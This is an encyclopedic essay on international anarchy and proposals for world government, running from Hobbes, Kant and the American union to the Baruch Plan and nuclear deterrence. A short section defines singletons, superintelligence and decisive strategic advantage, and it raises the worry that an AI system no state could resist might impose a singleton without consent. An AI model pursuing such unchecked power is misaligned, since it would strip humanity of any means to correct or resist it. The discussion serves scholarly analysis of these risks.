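# World government, singletons and whether AI could end international anarchy

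## What anarchy, a world state and a singleton are

World government is the idea of all humankind living under one political authority. Kings, popes, poets and philosophers have proposed versions of it since ancient times, often as a way to end war, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006). No such authority exists. When two states quarrel, no court can compel both of them to appear, and no police force exists to enforce a judgment against the loser. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might end it by helping governments reach and keep agreements that they cannot make or keep now, or by giving one government, company or machine enough power to rule all the others.

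### Anarchy and the security dilemma

In international relations, anarchy is the absence of any authority above states that can make and enforce binding decisions. Lechner (2017), in *Anarchy in International Relations*, separates the everyday sense of chaos from the two senses scholars use, which are the lack of a common superior and the relation between states that are at least nominally equal. Scholars word the definition differently. *Twenty Common Definitions of “Anarchy”* lists Kenneth Waltz, the leading theorist of the "neorealist" school, as describing an absence of government and elsewhere an absence of hierarchy, while others describe the absence of an enforcer. The choice can matter because a world court without police would end anarchy if the term means the lack of a common authority, but would change little if it means the lack of an enforcer.

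States in anarchy sign treaties, exchange ambassadors and mostly respect one another's borders. Hedley Bull and other members of the "English school" of international relations conclude that states can form a society with real norms even without a ruler. So anyone who claims that anarchy causes insecurity is describing a tendency, and needs to explain how anarchy produces it.

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups that live side by side without a higher authority must worry about attack, even if none of them is an aggressor. When one group gathers power to protect itself, its neighbours feel less safe and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group more reason to worry than before.

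Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrates this with the British and German navies before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open. Such a fleet could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies, so it threatened Germany whatever the British intended. When Germany built up a powerful navy, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, warned the king that if the German fleet ever became the stronger, the German army could conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring anyone closer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but British leaders often forgot that they could seize German trade and colonies in any quarrel. Jervis acknowledges that the German navy really was an anti-British instrument, so only the British side of the case shows how a fleet can threaten another country without hostile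 intent.

Jervis uses the stag hunt, a parable from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, to explain why states don't simply agree to disarm. If all the hunters keep their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, so their interests do not conflict. Yet a hunter who suspects that someone else will leave does better to take the rabbit now, and voicing the suspicion makes the others more likely to leave too. Disarmament has the same structure, with the added difficulty that a government that sincerely wants peace cannot bind its successors. Even if its neighbours knew its intentions perfectly today, they would not know what to expect in ten years.

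Jervis then asks why we are not all dead. Part of his answer is that states are hard to destroy. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what the others do, while one that a surprise attack could destroy has to arm early and distrust everyone, and it may strike at the slightest provocation or join a larger, safer unit. How dangerous anarchy is therefore depends a good deal on geography and weapons, and a new technology can make it milder or much worse.

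### Hobbes's argument and where he stopped it

The classic argument for a common power dates from 1651 and concerns individuals. In *The Leviathan*, the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal because even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or with the help of friends. People of equal ability have equal hopes, so when two of them want something they cannot share, they become enemies. Since anyone may attack, it is reasonable to attack first, and people who would be content to live within modest bounds have to expand to stay alive. Others fight for reputation. Hobbes counts as war the whole period in which people are known to be ready to fight, even when no one is fighting. Nobody farms or builds in such a period, because somebody else may take the result.

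Hobbes argues that promises alone cannot get people out of the state of nature, because "covenants, without the sword, are but words". A small band does not protect them, since a few extra men on the other side are enough to defeat it. A large crowd does not protect them either if all follow their own judgment, because they obstruct one another. An alliance against a common enemy falls apart once it has won. Hobbes's solution is for everyone to give up the right of self-government to one man or one assembly, on condition that everyone else does the same. He adds that people can also leave the state of nature through conquest, when a sovereign takes power by force and spares the defeated in return for obedience.

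Kings have no common power over them either, and Hobbes describes them in the "posture of gladiators", with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He did not conclude that they need a common ruler, because rulers who arm themselves in this way protect their subjects' work, and so their subjects do not suffer the misery of individuals without a state. He thought leagues between states were lawful and profitable for as long as they last. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his position as the first statement of the view that a world state is unnecessary.

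Not everyone found this reassuring. In 1713 the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French writer, extended the argument to the princes of Europe and urged them to form a permanent federation by contract. Rousseau, commenting on the plan, thought that states had ended private wars but started national ones a thousand times more terrible. He called the plan perfectly rational but expected no ruler to accept it. He thought only a revolution could bring it about, and that the revolution might do more harm at once than the federation would prevent for ages.

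Hobbes's exception for states assumes that a state can protect the people inside it while it stays ready for war with other states. That was plausible when armies fought with muskets, but it is much less plausible once a war can kill most of a state's subjects in an afternoon. The political theorist Daniel Deudney has argued that nuclear weapons leave states about as vulnerable as individuals in Hobbes's state of nature. If he is right, Hobbes's argument for a common power applies to states too, though Rousseau's worry about the harm done in creating one remains.

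### Kant's federation of free states

Immanuel Kant shared much of this diagnosis but wanted a different remedy. In his 1795 essay *Perpetual Peace*, he treats states without common law as being at war even when nobody is fighting. He argued that every state should become a republic, because citizens who must fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one. The republics should then join a federation of free states that has no power over its members and exists only to keep each of them secure and free. Finally, every country should receive foreign visitors without hostility.

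Kant admits that reason requires more than a league. States, like individuals, ought to give up their lawless freedom and form a growing "state of nations" that would eventually include everyone, though he has three doubts about this idea.

Kant had three doubts about a world state. The first was whether it was feasible, since laws lose their force as a government extends its reach, and differences of language and religion keep peoples apart. The second was that states do not want such a union and "reject in practice what is correct in theory". The third, which later writers quote most often, was that if one power absorbed the rest into a universal monarchy, the result would be a "soulless despotism" that stifled everything good and then collapsed into anarchy. Kant remarks in the first supplement to *Toward Perpetual Peace* that every state, or its ruler, would nevertheless like to secure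 lasting peace by ruling the world itself. Because of these doubts, he proposed a league of states, which he describes as a mere substitute for a world republic and always in danger of failing.

Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* argues that Kant kept a world federation as the goal and objected only to forcing states into it, although readers have usually concluded that he rejected the idea. On this reading, his warning about despotism applies to a single state that absorbs the others, not to a federation that states join freely. Individuals in a state of nature have no laws to lose, so even a bad government is a gain for them. But states already have laws, sometimes good ones, and a union imposed by the strongest may destroy them. Forcing a state to join would also override its citizens' right to decide for themselves, even if they live under a tyrant, because they may want to be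 rid of him without wanting to join the liberators' federation.

On Kleingeld's reading, Kant does not flatly contradict himself within one paragraph, which is a good reason to prefer it. The reading also shows where Kant disagrees with the philosopher Thomas Carson, whom Kleingeld quotes. Carson thinks Kant should have drawn the opposite conclusion, because if the great powers agreed on a world state, they could unite and compel everyone else to join. Anyone who expects AI to give a few governments overwhelming power will have to decide whether Kant or Carson is right.

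Friedrich Gentz pointed out the league's own weakness in 1800. States honour a free treaty only as long as no signatory has both the will and the power to break it, and in those conditions there would be peace without the treaty. Kleingeld replies that a standing forum for mediation can prevent some wars and shorten others. This rebuts the charge that leagues achieve nothing, but such a forum does little about a member that has both the will and the power to break the treaty.

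### Kinds of authority above the state

Between full anarchy and a single world ruler there are several arrangements that are easy to run together.

Collective security is an arrangement in which sovereign states promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Saint-Pierre's plan included a form of it, in which the members would declare any state that broke the treaty a public enemy and jointly attack it at common expense. The plan also gave a permanent congress the power to judge every dispute, which went further than a mutual promise and was a step towards hierarchy.

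Hierarchy is a relation in which one state or body has some authority over another, in a few matters or in many. A state can therefore be under hierarchy in trade and under anarchy in war, as members of the European Union are. Craig notes in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) that they accepted common institutions that reduce their sovereignty but kept decisions on security and defence for themselves, so the Union could not stop Britain, then a member, from joining the war in Iraq.

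A world government is any set of global institutions with authority to make binding rules for states or people everywhere. In the early fourteenth century, the Italian poet Dante wanted a universal monarch who would settle disputes between kings but leave them their kingdoms. Some writers use a stricter definition. The international lawyer Richard Falk requires, among other things, the complete disarmament of states and a global legislature that can enforce its laws. He also thinks humane governance is possible without any of this.

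A world state is a world government that holds a monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. Dante's world government might not have qualified, since the kings under it might have kept their soldiers. Anacharsis Cloots, a radical of the French revolutionary period, wanted to replace separate states with one republic of all humanity, which would have left nobody else with an army. The political scientist Alexander Wendt has argued that the present system will inevitably become a world state.

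"Singleton" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its supremacy. The agency need not be a government, so an AI system that no state could resist would make the world a singleton even if it passed no laws and left existing states in place. A world state would not qualify if it could lose a civil war.

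Four more terms come from the debate about AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all of those tasks. An intelligence explosion is the rapid, self-reinforcing progress that could follow once AI does AI research. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get the outcomes it prefers against all rivals and to keep that position. The worry is that an intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into a decisive strategic advantage, which its holder could then use to set up a singleton without anyone else's consent.

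### Four questions for any replacement of anarchy

Plans for ending anarchy differ enormously in date and ambition, but the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. How would it arise? States might consent to it, a victor might impose it, or it might grow out of smaller arrangements that nobody meant as a world government. The route matters in itself, since a good destination does not excuse every way of reaching it.
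2. Who would enforce it? Some body has to act against a violator, including a powerful one. Short of that, the parties need verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping an agreement, and credible commitments, which are promises that others have good reason to believe.
3. By what right would it rule? Legitimacy can mean the right to rule, or it can mean the belief of those under a ruler that the ruler has that right. A regime may have either one without the other.
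4. How could it fail? It could break down into the wars that it was supposed to prevent. It could also last, and be a tyranny with no foreign power left to oppose it and no country to flee to. The extreme case is lock-in, a state of affairs in which institutions or values become fixed for a very long time, including any mistakes in them.

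## The American union of states and the danger of civil war

A world government would end interstate war by definition, because any war between its members would count as a civil war, but renaming these wars would not save lives. The American philosopher John Rawls, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought a world government would become either a global despotism or a "fragile empire torn by frequent civil strife", as regions and peoples fought for their freedom.

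Kenneth Waltz explained how this might come about in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States will not entrust their safety to a central agency unless it can protect them. The stronger they are, and the more they fear one another, the more power the agency needs. But as its power grows, its members have more reason to fight for control of it. A weak agency avoids that danger but cannot hold its members together. Waltz therefore called the prospect of world government "an invitation to prepare for world civil war". On this reasoning, states could start arming before any world government existed, since each would want to be strong when the government was founded.

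Waltz also noted that the deadliest wars of the century after Napoleon took place within states. He cited estimates of up to 20 million dead in China's Taiping Rebellion and about 600,000 in the American Civil War. The American case is the more useful test of his argument because the states formed their union by consent, largely to avoid fighting one another. The union held for seventy-two years before collapsing into a war over secession.

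### A union held together by mutual restraint

After the War of Independence, the thirteen American states had a Congress that could ask them for money and soldiers but could not force them to provide either. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote the essays in *The Federalist* to defend the constitution proposed in 1787. In them, Hamilton predicted that if the states separated, neighbours would quarrel over land, trade and debts. They would fortify their frontiers and keep standing armies, and constant danger would persuade citizens to accept stronger rulers. Americans would therefore lose their liberty to the security dilemma even in years without a war. However, a central government with a large army might take away their liberty sooner.

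Deudney's *The Philadelphian System* (1995) presents the constitution as a way out of this choice. The article uses the word "negarchy" for an order in which the parts restrain one another and none commands the rest. On this account, the union of 1787 to 1861 was neither a real state, because it had no monopoly of legitimate violence, nor a system of states, because its members had given up too much autonomy.

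Sovereignty lay with the people, who lent some powers to the union and others to the states, so neither government could claim all of them. Every state had two senators whatever its size, and Madison said this equal vote helped preserve the sovereignty the states still had. A bill normally had to pass the House, the Senate and the president, which gave a large minority several chances to stop it. Americans never settled who would decide if these bodies disagreed about the union itself. John C. Calhoun of South Carolina held that the people of each state remained sovereign, while Daniel Webster of Massachusetts held that sovereignty belonged to a national majority.

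The framers also divided control of armed force. Congress could raise an army but could not fund it for more than two years at a time. It could call out the state militias to enforce federal law, put down insurrections or repel an invasion, but the states trained the men and appointed their officers. Leider (2020), in *Federalism and the Military Power of the United States*, argues that this division was a deliberate check on the misuse of force and made offensive war harder. Madison estimated that a country could keep at most one person in a hundred under arms as a regular soldier, which would limit the United States to an army of 25,000 to 30,000 men. He thought the states could oppose it with nearly half a million armed citizens.

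Such a union could still enforce its laws, as long as most of the states were willing to help. In 1794 farmers in western Pennsylvania violently resisted a federal tax on whiskey. The regular army was occupied in Ohio, so President Washington ordered out fifteen thousand militiamen, as the Journal of the American Revolution's *The Tree of Liberty* (2025) recounts. The resistance collapsed almost without a fight. But eight years earlier, the Massachusetts militia had refused to suppress a revolt of debtors led by Daniel Shays, a retired officer. The framers accepted that militiamen might sometimes refuse a good government's orders, because their ability to refuse also protected people against a bad government.

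The overwhelming majority of disputes among American states have not led to war, as Constituting America's *Foresight on Consequences of World War I* points out. The Civil War was an enormous exception.

### How slavery and new land broke the union

The restraints protected governments from one another but did nothing for enslaved people, who numbered almost four million by 1860. They had no vote or veto, and Southern militias helped keep them in slavery. Peace among the states depended on leaving slavery alone where it already existed.

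Growth made that bargain hard to keep. The North's population rose faster, so the North came to dominate the House, and the South relied on the Senate for its veto. Because every new state brought two more senators, Congress tended to admit free and slave states in pairs, as it did with Maine and Missouri. Then the war with Mexico added more than 500,000 square miles where slavery had been illegal, and the two sections disputed which of them could expand there. This contest ruptured the party system, according to The American Conservative. In Kansas, where Congress left the question to the settlers, the two sides killed one another. After Minnesota and Oregon entered as free states in 1858 and 1859, the South's position looked irrecoverable without expansion into the Caribbean. *The Philadelphian System* quotes the historian David Potter on the resulting paradox, in which Northerners who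 believed in a single nation resisted its growth while Southerners who denied that it was a nation wanted to extend it in every direction.

This partly resembles the security dilemma, since each section's gain alarmed the other. But the hunters in Jervis's stag hunt all want the stag, while slaveholders and their opponents wanted incompatible things. A system of vetoes could postpone that conflict but not resolve it.

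Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to keep slavery out of the territories, and seven states seceded. A peace conference in Washington failed. The regular army had only about 16,000 men, most of them in the West, and about a quarter of its officers left to join the Confederacy. So when Confederate guns fired on Fort Sumter in April 1861, Lincoln called for the state militias, as George Washington had done to subdue a few thousand farmers. This time the rebels were states, and the call enlarged the rebellion, as Virginia, Arkansas, North Carolina and Tennessee seceded rather than march against them.

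Older histories put the Civil War dead at about 620,000. In 2011 the historian J. David Hacker compared the 1860 and 1870 censuses to estimate how many men were missing who should still have been alive. His estimate was about 750,000, with a range from 650,000 to 850,000. Barceló, Jensen and colleagues (2024) used complete census records in *New Estimates of US Civil War Mortality from Full-Census Records* and lowered the estimate to about 698,000. Both methods count missing men, so they leave out women. The newer figure is about one in 45 people in the country at the time. The same share of today's world population would be roughly 180 million.

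The war also ended slavery, which seventy-two years of mutual restraint had not done, so it would be wrong to treat all these deaths simply as losses from a failed union. The system of restraint did not survive the war. The historian James McPherson observed that Americans generally treated "United States" as a plural before 1861 and as a singular after 1865.

Deudney, in *Bounding Power*, extends the lesson to the whole world and argues that security in the nuclear age requires a world government whose parts restrain one another. Marquis and Coyne, in *The Philadelphian System and International Federalism*, reject the idea that the American system would work internationally. There are good reasons to doubt that it would. The early union had an ocean between itself and the great powers, and most of its political institutions followed English models. It could also meet its citizens' demand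 for land at the expense of Native Americans and Mexico. Inoguchi (2008), reviewing *Bounding Power*, distinguishes material restraints on violence from those that people build, and the early Americans had an unusual amount of help from the material kind.

A world union would have no ocean around it and no outsiders to take land from. This would make it safer in one respect, because no new territory could upset the balance among its members, though uneven growth in population and wealth still could. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* reports Deudney's argument that a world government would have another advantage, because it would have no foreign threats with which to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent, as governments do now. It could, however, use the threat of rebellion instead. The lack of an enemy would also remove one reason for the members to stay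 together, a serious loss if, as the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought, a government cannot create the community it depends on.

### What the records of war can tell

One case cannot settle how dangerous civil war is compared with interstate war. James Fearon and David Laitin (2003), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, counted 25 interstate wars between 1945 and 1999, with about 3.3 million battle deaths, and 127 civil wars that killed about 16.2 million people. The civil wars killed about five times as many people, but the count leaves out nearly all of the Second World War, which killed more than fifty million. If it started in 1939, interstate war would have a far higher death toll than civil war.

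Death tolls in recent years depend just as heavily on single wars. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) records conflicts in which at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. Siri Aas Rustad (2025) used UCDP data in *Conflict Trends*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), to count 61 such conflicts in 2024, the most since 1946. All but a handful took place inside states. Yet Russia's war against Ukraine accounted for about 76,000 of the year's roughly 129,000 battle deaths. In 2022, UCDP recorded more battle deaths in Ethiopia's civil war than in Ukraine, over 100,000 compared with over 80,000.

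None of these numbers should be read as a forecast for a world state. Today's civil wars happen mostly in poor countries with weak governments, and foreign states often arm one side or both. A world state might be rich and strong, and there would be no foreign states to arm rebels. On the other hand, Fearon and Laitin found that civil war is likelier in countries with large populations and rough terrain, and a world state would have the largest possible population and include all the world's rough terrain. There has been no war between two states with large nuclear arsenals, but eighty years is too short a period to show how rare such wars are. Counts of battle deaths also leave out deaths from famine and disease. They omit killings by governments outside battle too, which matter a great deal to anyone worried about tyranny.

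### A break-even calculation

Since the data cannot give the answer, it helps to ask what the answer would have to be for a union to save lives. All the numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that under anarchy one great interstate war breaks out per century on average and kills 100 million people. Suppose also that small local rebellions kill the same number of people with or without a union, so that they cancel out. The union ends interstate war but runs the risk of civil wars across its whole territory. If *f* is the number of these wars per century and *D* is the number of people each one kills, in millions, the union saves lives when

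*f* × *D* < 100.

Halving the frequency of war saves as many lives as halving its deadliness. A union that only turned wars between states into civil wars, without making them rarer or less deadly, would save no lives.

Two other costs lower the limit. Founding the union might provoke a war, as Rousseau feared. A 30% chance of a war that kills 100 million is an expected loss of 30 million, or 15 million per century if the union lasts two centuries. The union might also kill its own subjects. If it kills 20 million of them per century, the condition becomes

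*f* × *D* < 100 − 15 − 20 = 65.

| Deaths in each union-wide civil war | Break-even number per century, no other costs | Break-even number per century, with founding and repression |
|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 2 | 1.3 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.65 |
| 200 million | 0.5 | 0.33 |

If civil wars in a world union were as deadly as the interstate wars they replaced, they would have to be at least 35% rarer for the union to save lives. If each killed 200 million people, which is close to the American Civil War's death rate applied to the whole world, they would have to happen no more than about once every three hundred years. The American union lasted seventy-two years before its civil war. At that frequency, a world union would save lives only if each war killed fewer than about 47 million people.

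The result depends on how long the union lasts. If it lasts one century, all 30 million deaths from its founding fall in that century and the limit drops to 50 million, but over ten centuries they average only 3 million a century and the limit rises to 77 million. Alexander Wendt expects that a union that collapsed would form again, in which case the deaths from more than one founding might have to be counted.

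These averages also count all deaths alike, although some wars could kill everyone. Jebari and Adler (2025) argue in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that only a war between great powers would use enough nuclear or biological weapons to threaten human extinction, so insurgencies and other small conflicts do not pose this risk. Suppose interstate war has a 1% chance per century of killing all eight billion people now alive. That adds 80 million expected deaths to the death toll of anarchy and raises the limit from 65 to 145, even without counting future generations.

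The larger limit applies only if the union's own civil wars stay too small to carry that risk. The American Civil War grew large because whole states left the union and took their militias with them. If a world union split in the same way while its members still had nuclear arsenals, the two halves would in effect be great powers. A union whose members had no weapons of mass destruction could therefore be much safer, even with many minor revolts, than one with a single revolt and thousands of warheads.

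### A centre that nobody could fight

Disarming the member states makes a civil war smaller, but arming the central government might prevent one, because rebels who knew they would lose within days would have little reason to start. Madison's limit of one soldier per hundred people existed because a country has to feed and pay its soldiers and do without their work. An army of autonomous drones and robots would have no such limit. Its machines also would not resign, as officers did in 1861, or refuse to march, as the Massachusetts militia did.

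This is a serious reply to Waltz, but it answers only half of his argument. Overwhelming force deters people who do not control it, but not a general, minister or engineer who might be able to seize it, and it makes control more valuable. Rivals would fight for the command system instead of fighting on the battlefield. A coup might kill very few people and leave the winner in charge of everyone else. If the forces split between two claimants, the civil war could be worse than any that lightly armed rebels could fight.

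Successful deterrence also does harm, because it prevents justified revolts as well as unjustified ones. *The Philadelphian System* quotes John Locke, who thought a person was far worse off exposed to one man who commands 100,000 others than to 100,000 men acting separately. Revolt matters even more under a world government, because its victims have no foreign country to turn to. Fear of revolt gives rulers some reason to govern tolerably, but a ruler with an automated army would have much less reason to do so, because they would no longer need the population's cooperation.

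Some invented numbers illustrate the tradeoff between preventing civil war and risking tyranny. Suppose automated forces cut union-wide civil wars from one every two centuries to one every twenty centuries, and each war would have killed 100 million people. That saves an average of 45 million lives per century. Suppose also that, without the threat of revolt, a tyranny could arise that kills 500 million. The gain disappears if the automated forces raise the chance of such a tyranny by nine percentage points per century. No one can estimate that increase well enough to know whether it would be above or below nine points. Counting only deaths also leaves out the people who would live under the tyranny, perhaps for many generations.

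However, the American case shows that revolt can serve a bad cause. The rebels of 1861 fought to preserve slavery, and the central government's armies destroyed it. Member states that keep their own weapons can use them to protect a local tyranny as well as to resist a global one. Whether revolt is worth keeping as a check depends on which side will have the better cause, and the founders of a union cannot know that in advance.

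Deudney's later work offers a way to avoid giving the central government all the power. As Jebari and Adler describe it, several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use the most dangerous weapons. The same rule could govern an automated army, with each region of the world holding one key. By mid-1861, eleven of the thirty-four American states had left the union. If using the army had required every state's key, the union could not have used it, and the secession would have succeeded. If a majority had been enough, the remaining states could have used the army against the eleven, who would have had a strong reason to seize or sabotage their share of it beforehand. Requiring more keys makes it easier for a region to break away or to oppress its own people without interference, while requiring fewer reduces the number of people who have to conspire to rule everyone.

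## The Baruch Plan and the campaign for world government after 1945

The great powers once negotiated seriously about putting their most dangerous weapons under a common authority. In June 1946, ten months after American aircraft destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs if other countries would accept international control of the atomic industry. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, note that no other armament attracted such proposals in the 1940s. They attribute this partly to a widespread belief that the next major war would wipe out cities and kill millions.

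### An authority to own the dangerous work

In January 1946 James Byrnes, the American secretary of state, asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee took advice from a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the design of the bomb at Los Alamos.

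The consultants started from the fact that most of the steps in making fuel for a power station are also steps in making a bomb. A country with a peaceful atomic industry would therefore never be far from having weapons. Inspectors could watch its plants, but they would be policing rivals who all had reason to cheat and to suspect one another of cheating. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, released in March 1946, concludes that inspection alone cannot control atomic energy while nations compete to develop it, and that the dangerous work must be taken out of national control.

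The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations (UN). It would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a bomb, while countries could run safer activities, such as power stations, under licence. This would make inspection much simpler, because only the Authority could lawfully run a plant for separating uranium. An inspector who found anyone else running one would not have to guess its purpose to know it was illegal.

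The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no single country would hold them all if the system broke down. A government might still send soldiers to seize a plant on its own soil. The consultants estimated that it would then need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a serious threat, during which the other members could go to war. They planned no international stockpile of bombs, so the war would be conventional, and the seized plant would be the first target. They were confident partly because they believed the Authority could "denature" fuel to make it useless for weapons, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out is not technically possible.

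The plan would have established a hierarchy in a single industry. Members would have kept their armies, and the Authority would have depended on them to fight for it. Lilienthal conceded that the plan was only a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security was unattainable.

### Punishment without a veto

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also thought a warning was not enough, so in his speech to the commission, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded swift and certain penalties for any country that made a bomb, separated bomb material, seized one of the Authority's plants or obstructed its staff. The UN Charter lets each of the five permanent members of the Security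 Council veto such penalties, but Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

Acheson, Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the veto was irrelevant. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty, the other members could go to war whatever the Security Council decided, and winning a vote there would not persuade them to fight if they did not want to. Removing the veto might have mattered in punishing a small country with a powerful protector, but punishing a great power meant a world war either way.

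Baruch's demand would still have weakened the veto, which the Soviet government saw as its main protection in a UN dominated by the United States and its allies. Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the Americans had also insisted on a veto when they negotiated the Charter, because they would not let other countries order American troops into battle.

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days after Baruch's speech by proposing a convention that would ban atomic weapons and require their destruction within three months. Each government would punish violators under its own laws, a committee would work out methods of enforcement, and the veto would stay. Soviet delegates later accepted periodic inspections of the plants that a country declared, but their proposals included almost nothing about finding undeclared ones, so a government could have cheated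 by not declaring a plant.

At the end of December 1946, ten of the commission's twelve members voted for a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet Union could still block the plan with its veto in the Security Council. In 1948 the UN General Assembly endorsed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, but its vote was not binding. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

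### Why neither side would go first

The United States and the Soviet Union both publicly supported eliminating atomic bombs and establishing some form of international control, but in opposite orders. Under the American plan, countries would first agree on a charter, and the Authority would then survey the world's uranium and thorium and take over atomic plants in stages. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the controls worked, and Baruch gave no date for this. The Soviet plan called for eliminating the bombs before international control began.

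Wallace compared the American offer to a card game in which the Soviet Union's two cards were American ignorance of its atomic research and of its uranium. He argued that Baruch was asking the Soviets to show both cards before the United States decided whether to continue. If the Americans then withdrew, in his view, they would still have their bombs and would know much more about which Soviet sites to target.

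The Americans had a similar worry about the sequence the Soviets proposed. Their army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. Vannevar Bush, a scientific adviser on Acheson's committee, argued that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets militarily superior. Truman told Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it.

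Moving in stages was supposed to solve this problem by letting each side risk a little at a time. But while the United States could scrap its bombs a few at a time and rebuild them if the agreement failed, the Soviet Union could not take back what foreign inspectors had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that the Soviet Union would have tolerated any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans.

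The evidence suggests that a better sequence would not have saved the plan. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko's view, forty years later, that Stalin would never have abandoned the programme and knew that Truman would not give up his own weapons. Baruch and his colleagues preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected American dominance to last for decades. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviets would need twenty years, but they tested a bomb less than three years after the vote.

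The Baruch Plan shows how easily an unwilling government can use the order of steps as an excuse. Each side could propose a disarmed world, sincerely or not, and rely on the other to refuse. Since neither government was willing, the plan's failure does not show that two willing governments would fail to agree on an order.

### Federation or empire

Some campaigners thought even the Baruch Plan was too modest, because countries that kept their armies could build atomic bombs again once a war had started. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Albert Einstein's 1946 demand for a world government with a constitution, the power to judge disputes between nations and sole control of offensive weapons. The United World Federalists, founded in 1947, wanted to turn the UN into a federation that could control armaments. Robert Hutchins, president of the University of Chicago, led a committee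 that published a draft world constitution in 1948.

The campaign for world government had serious political support. As late as 1950, a US Senate subcommittee was considering motions to make world federation American policy. But *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* dates the movement's decline from the failure of the Baruch Plan, after which the United States and the Soviet Union went ahead with their atomic weapons programs. The federalists needed a world government to eliminate atomic weapons, but no state would trust its safety to one while other states had those weapons or soon could.

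Others expected force to break this circle. James Burnham, an American political theorist, argued in *The Struggle for the World* (1947) that atomic weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilization or to a world empire that alone possessed them. He wanted the United States to bring down the Soviet state by subversion and, if that failed, to bomb Soviet military targets. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, a socialist and at times a pacifist, reached a similar position through his support for world government. Historians disagree about how far he went. He certainly wanted the United States to threaten war, and one listener remembered him calling for a nuclear attack before the Soviets had the bomb.

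The United States had four years to try this, and Zaidi and Dafoe give several reasons why it did not. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought they could contain the Soviet Union without fighting it. The United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners did not know where many of their targets were. The Soviet army would probably have overrun much of Europe in response. A monopoly on the most powerful weapon was therefore not a decisive strategic advantage. To build Burnham's empire, the United States would have needed many more bombs, far better intelligence and a government prepared to kill millions of people.

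### Hobbes's exception in the nuclear age

Hobbes thought states did not need a common power over them because they protected their subjects. The strongest theoretical case for such a power came from writers who argued that this reason no longer held. John Herz, who had named the security dilemma, argued in the 1950s that the modern state had owed its position to a "hard shell" of frontiers and fortresses, because people obeyed the state that could keep enemies out. Bombers and nuclear missiles go over the shell, so a state can no longer protect its people by defending its borders.

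Nuclear weapons also make states roughly equal, as Hobbes thought individuals were, because a small state that has them can destroy a large one. If vulnerability and equality made anarchy intolerable for people, they should now make it intolerable for states. Daniel Deudney calls the writers who drew this conclusion "nuclear one-worlders". He agrees with them about the problem but does not accept a world state as the solution. According to Jebari and Adler, he wants to demobilize the means of destruction, separate them and slow them down. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan would have done some of this by scattering the dangerous plants and ensuring that a state that seized one would need a year to build an arsenal. Alexander Wendt later used the nuclear argument as part of his case that a world state is inevitable.

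Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote on both Hobbes and nuclear deterrence, made two replies in the 1980s. The first was that deterrence can make anarchy bearable. In Hobbes's state of nature, people have reason to attack first because a dead enemy cannot retaliate. A state with missiles hidden in submarines can retaliate even after an attack has destroyed its cities, so its enemy gains little by striking first. States may therefore be as vulnerable as Hobbes's individuals without having the same reason to attack one another.

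The strength of this reply depends on how long deterrence has to work. If deterrence has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the chance over a century is about 10%. Nobody knows the true rate. A government that looks ten years ahead could reasonably accept either yearly rate, but someone who cares about the next five centuries could not.

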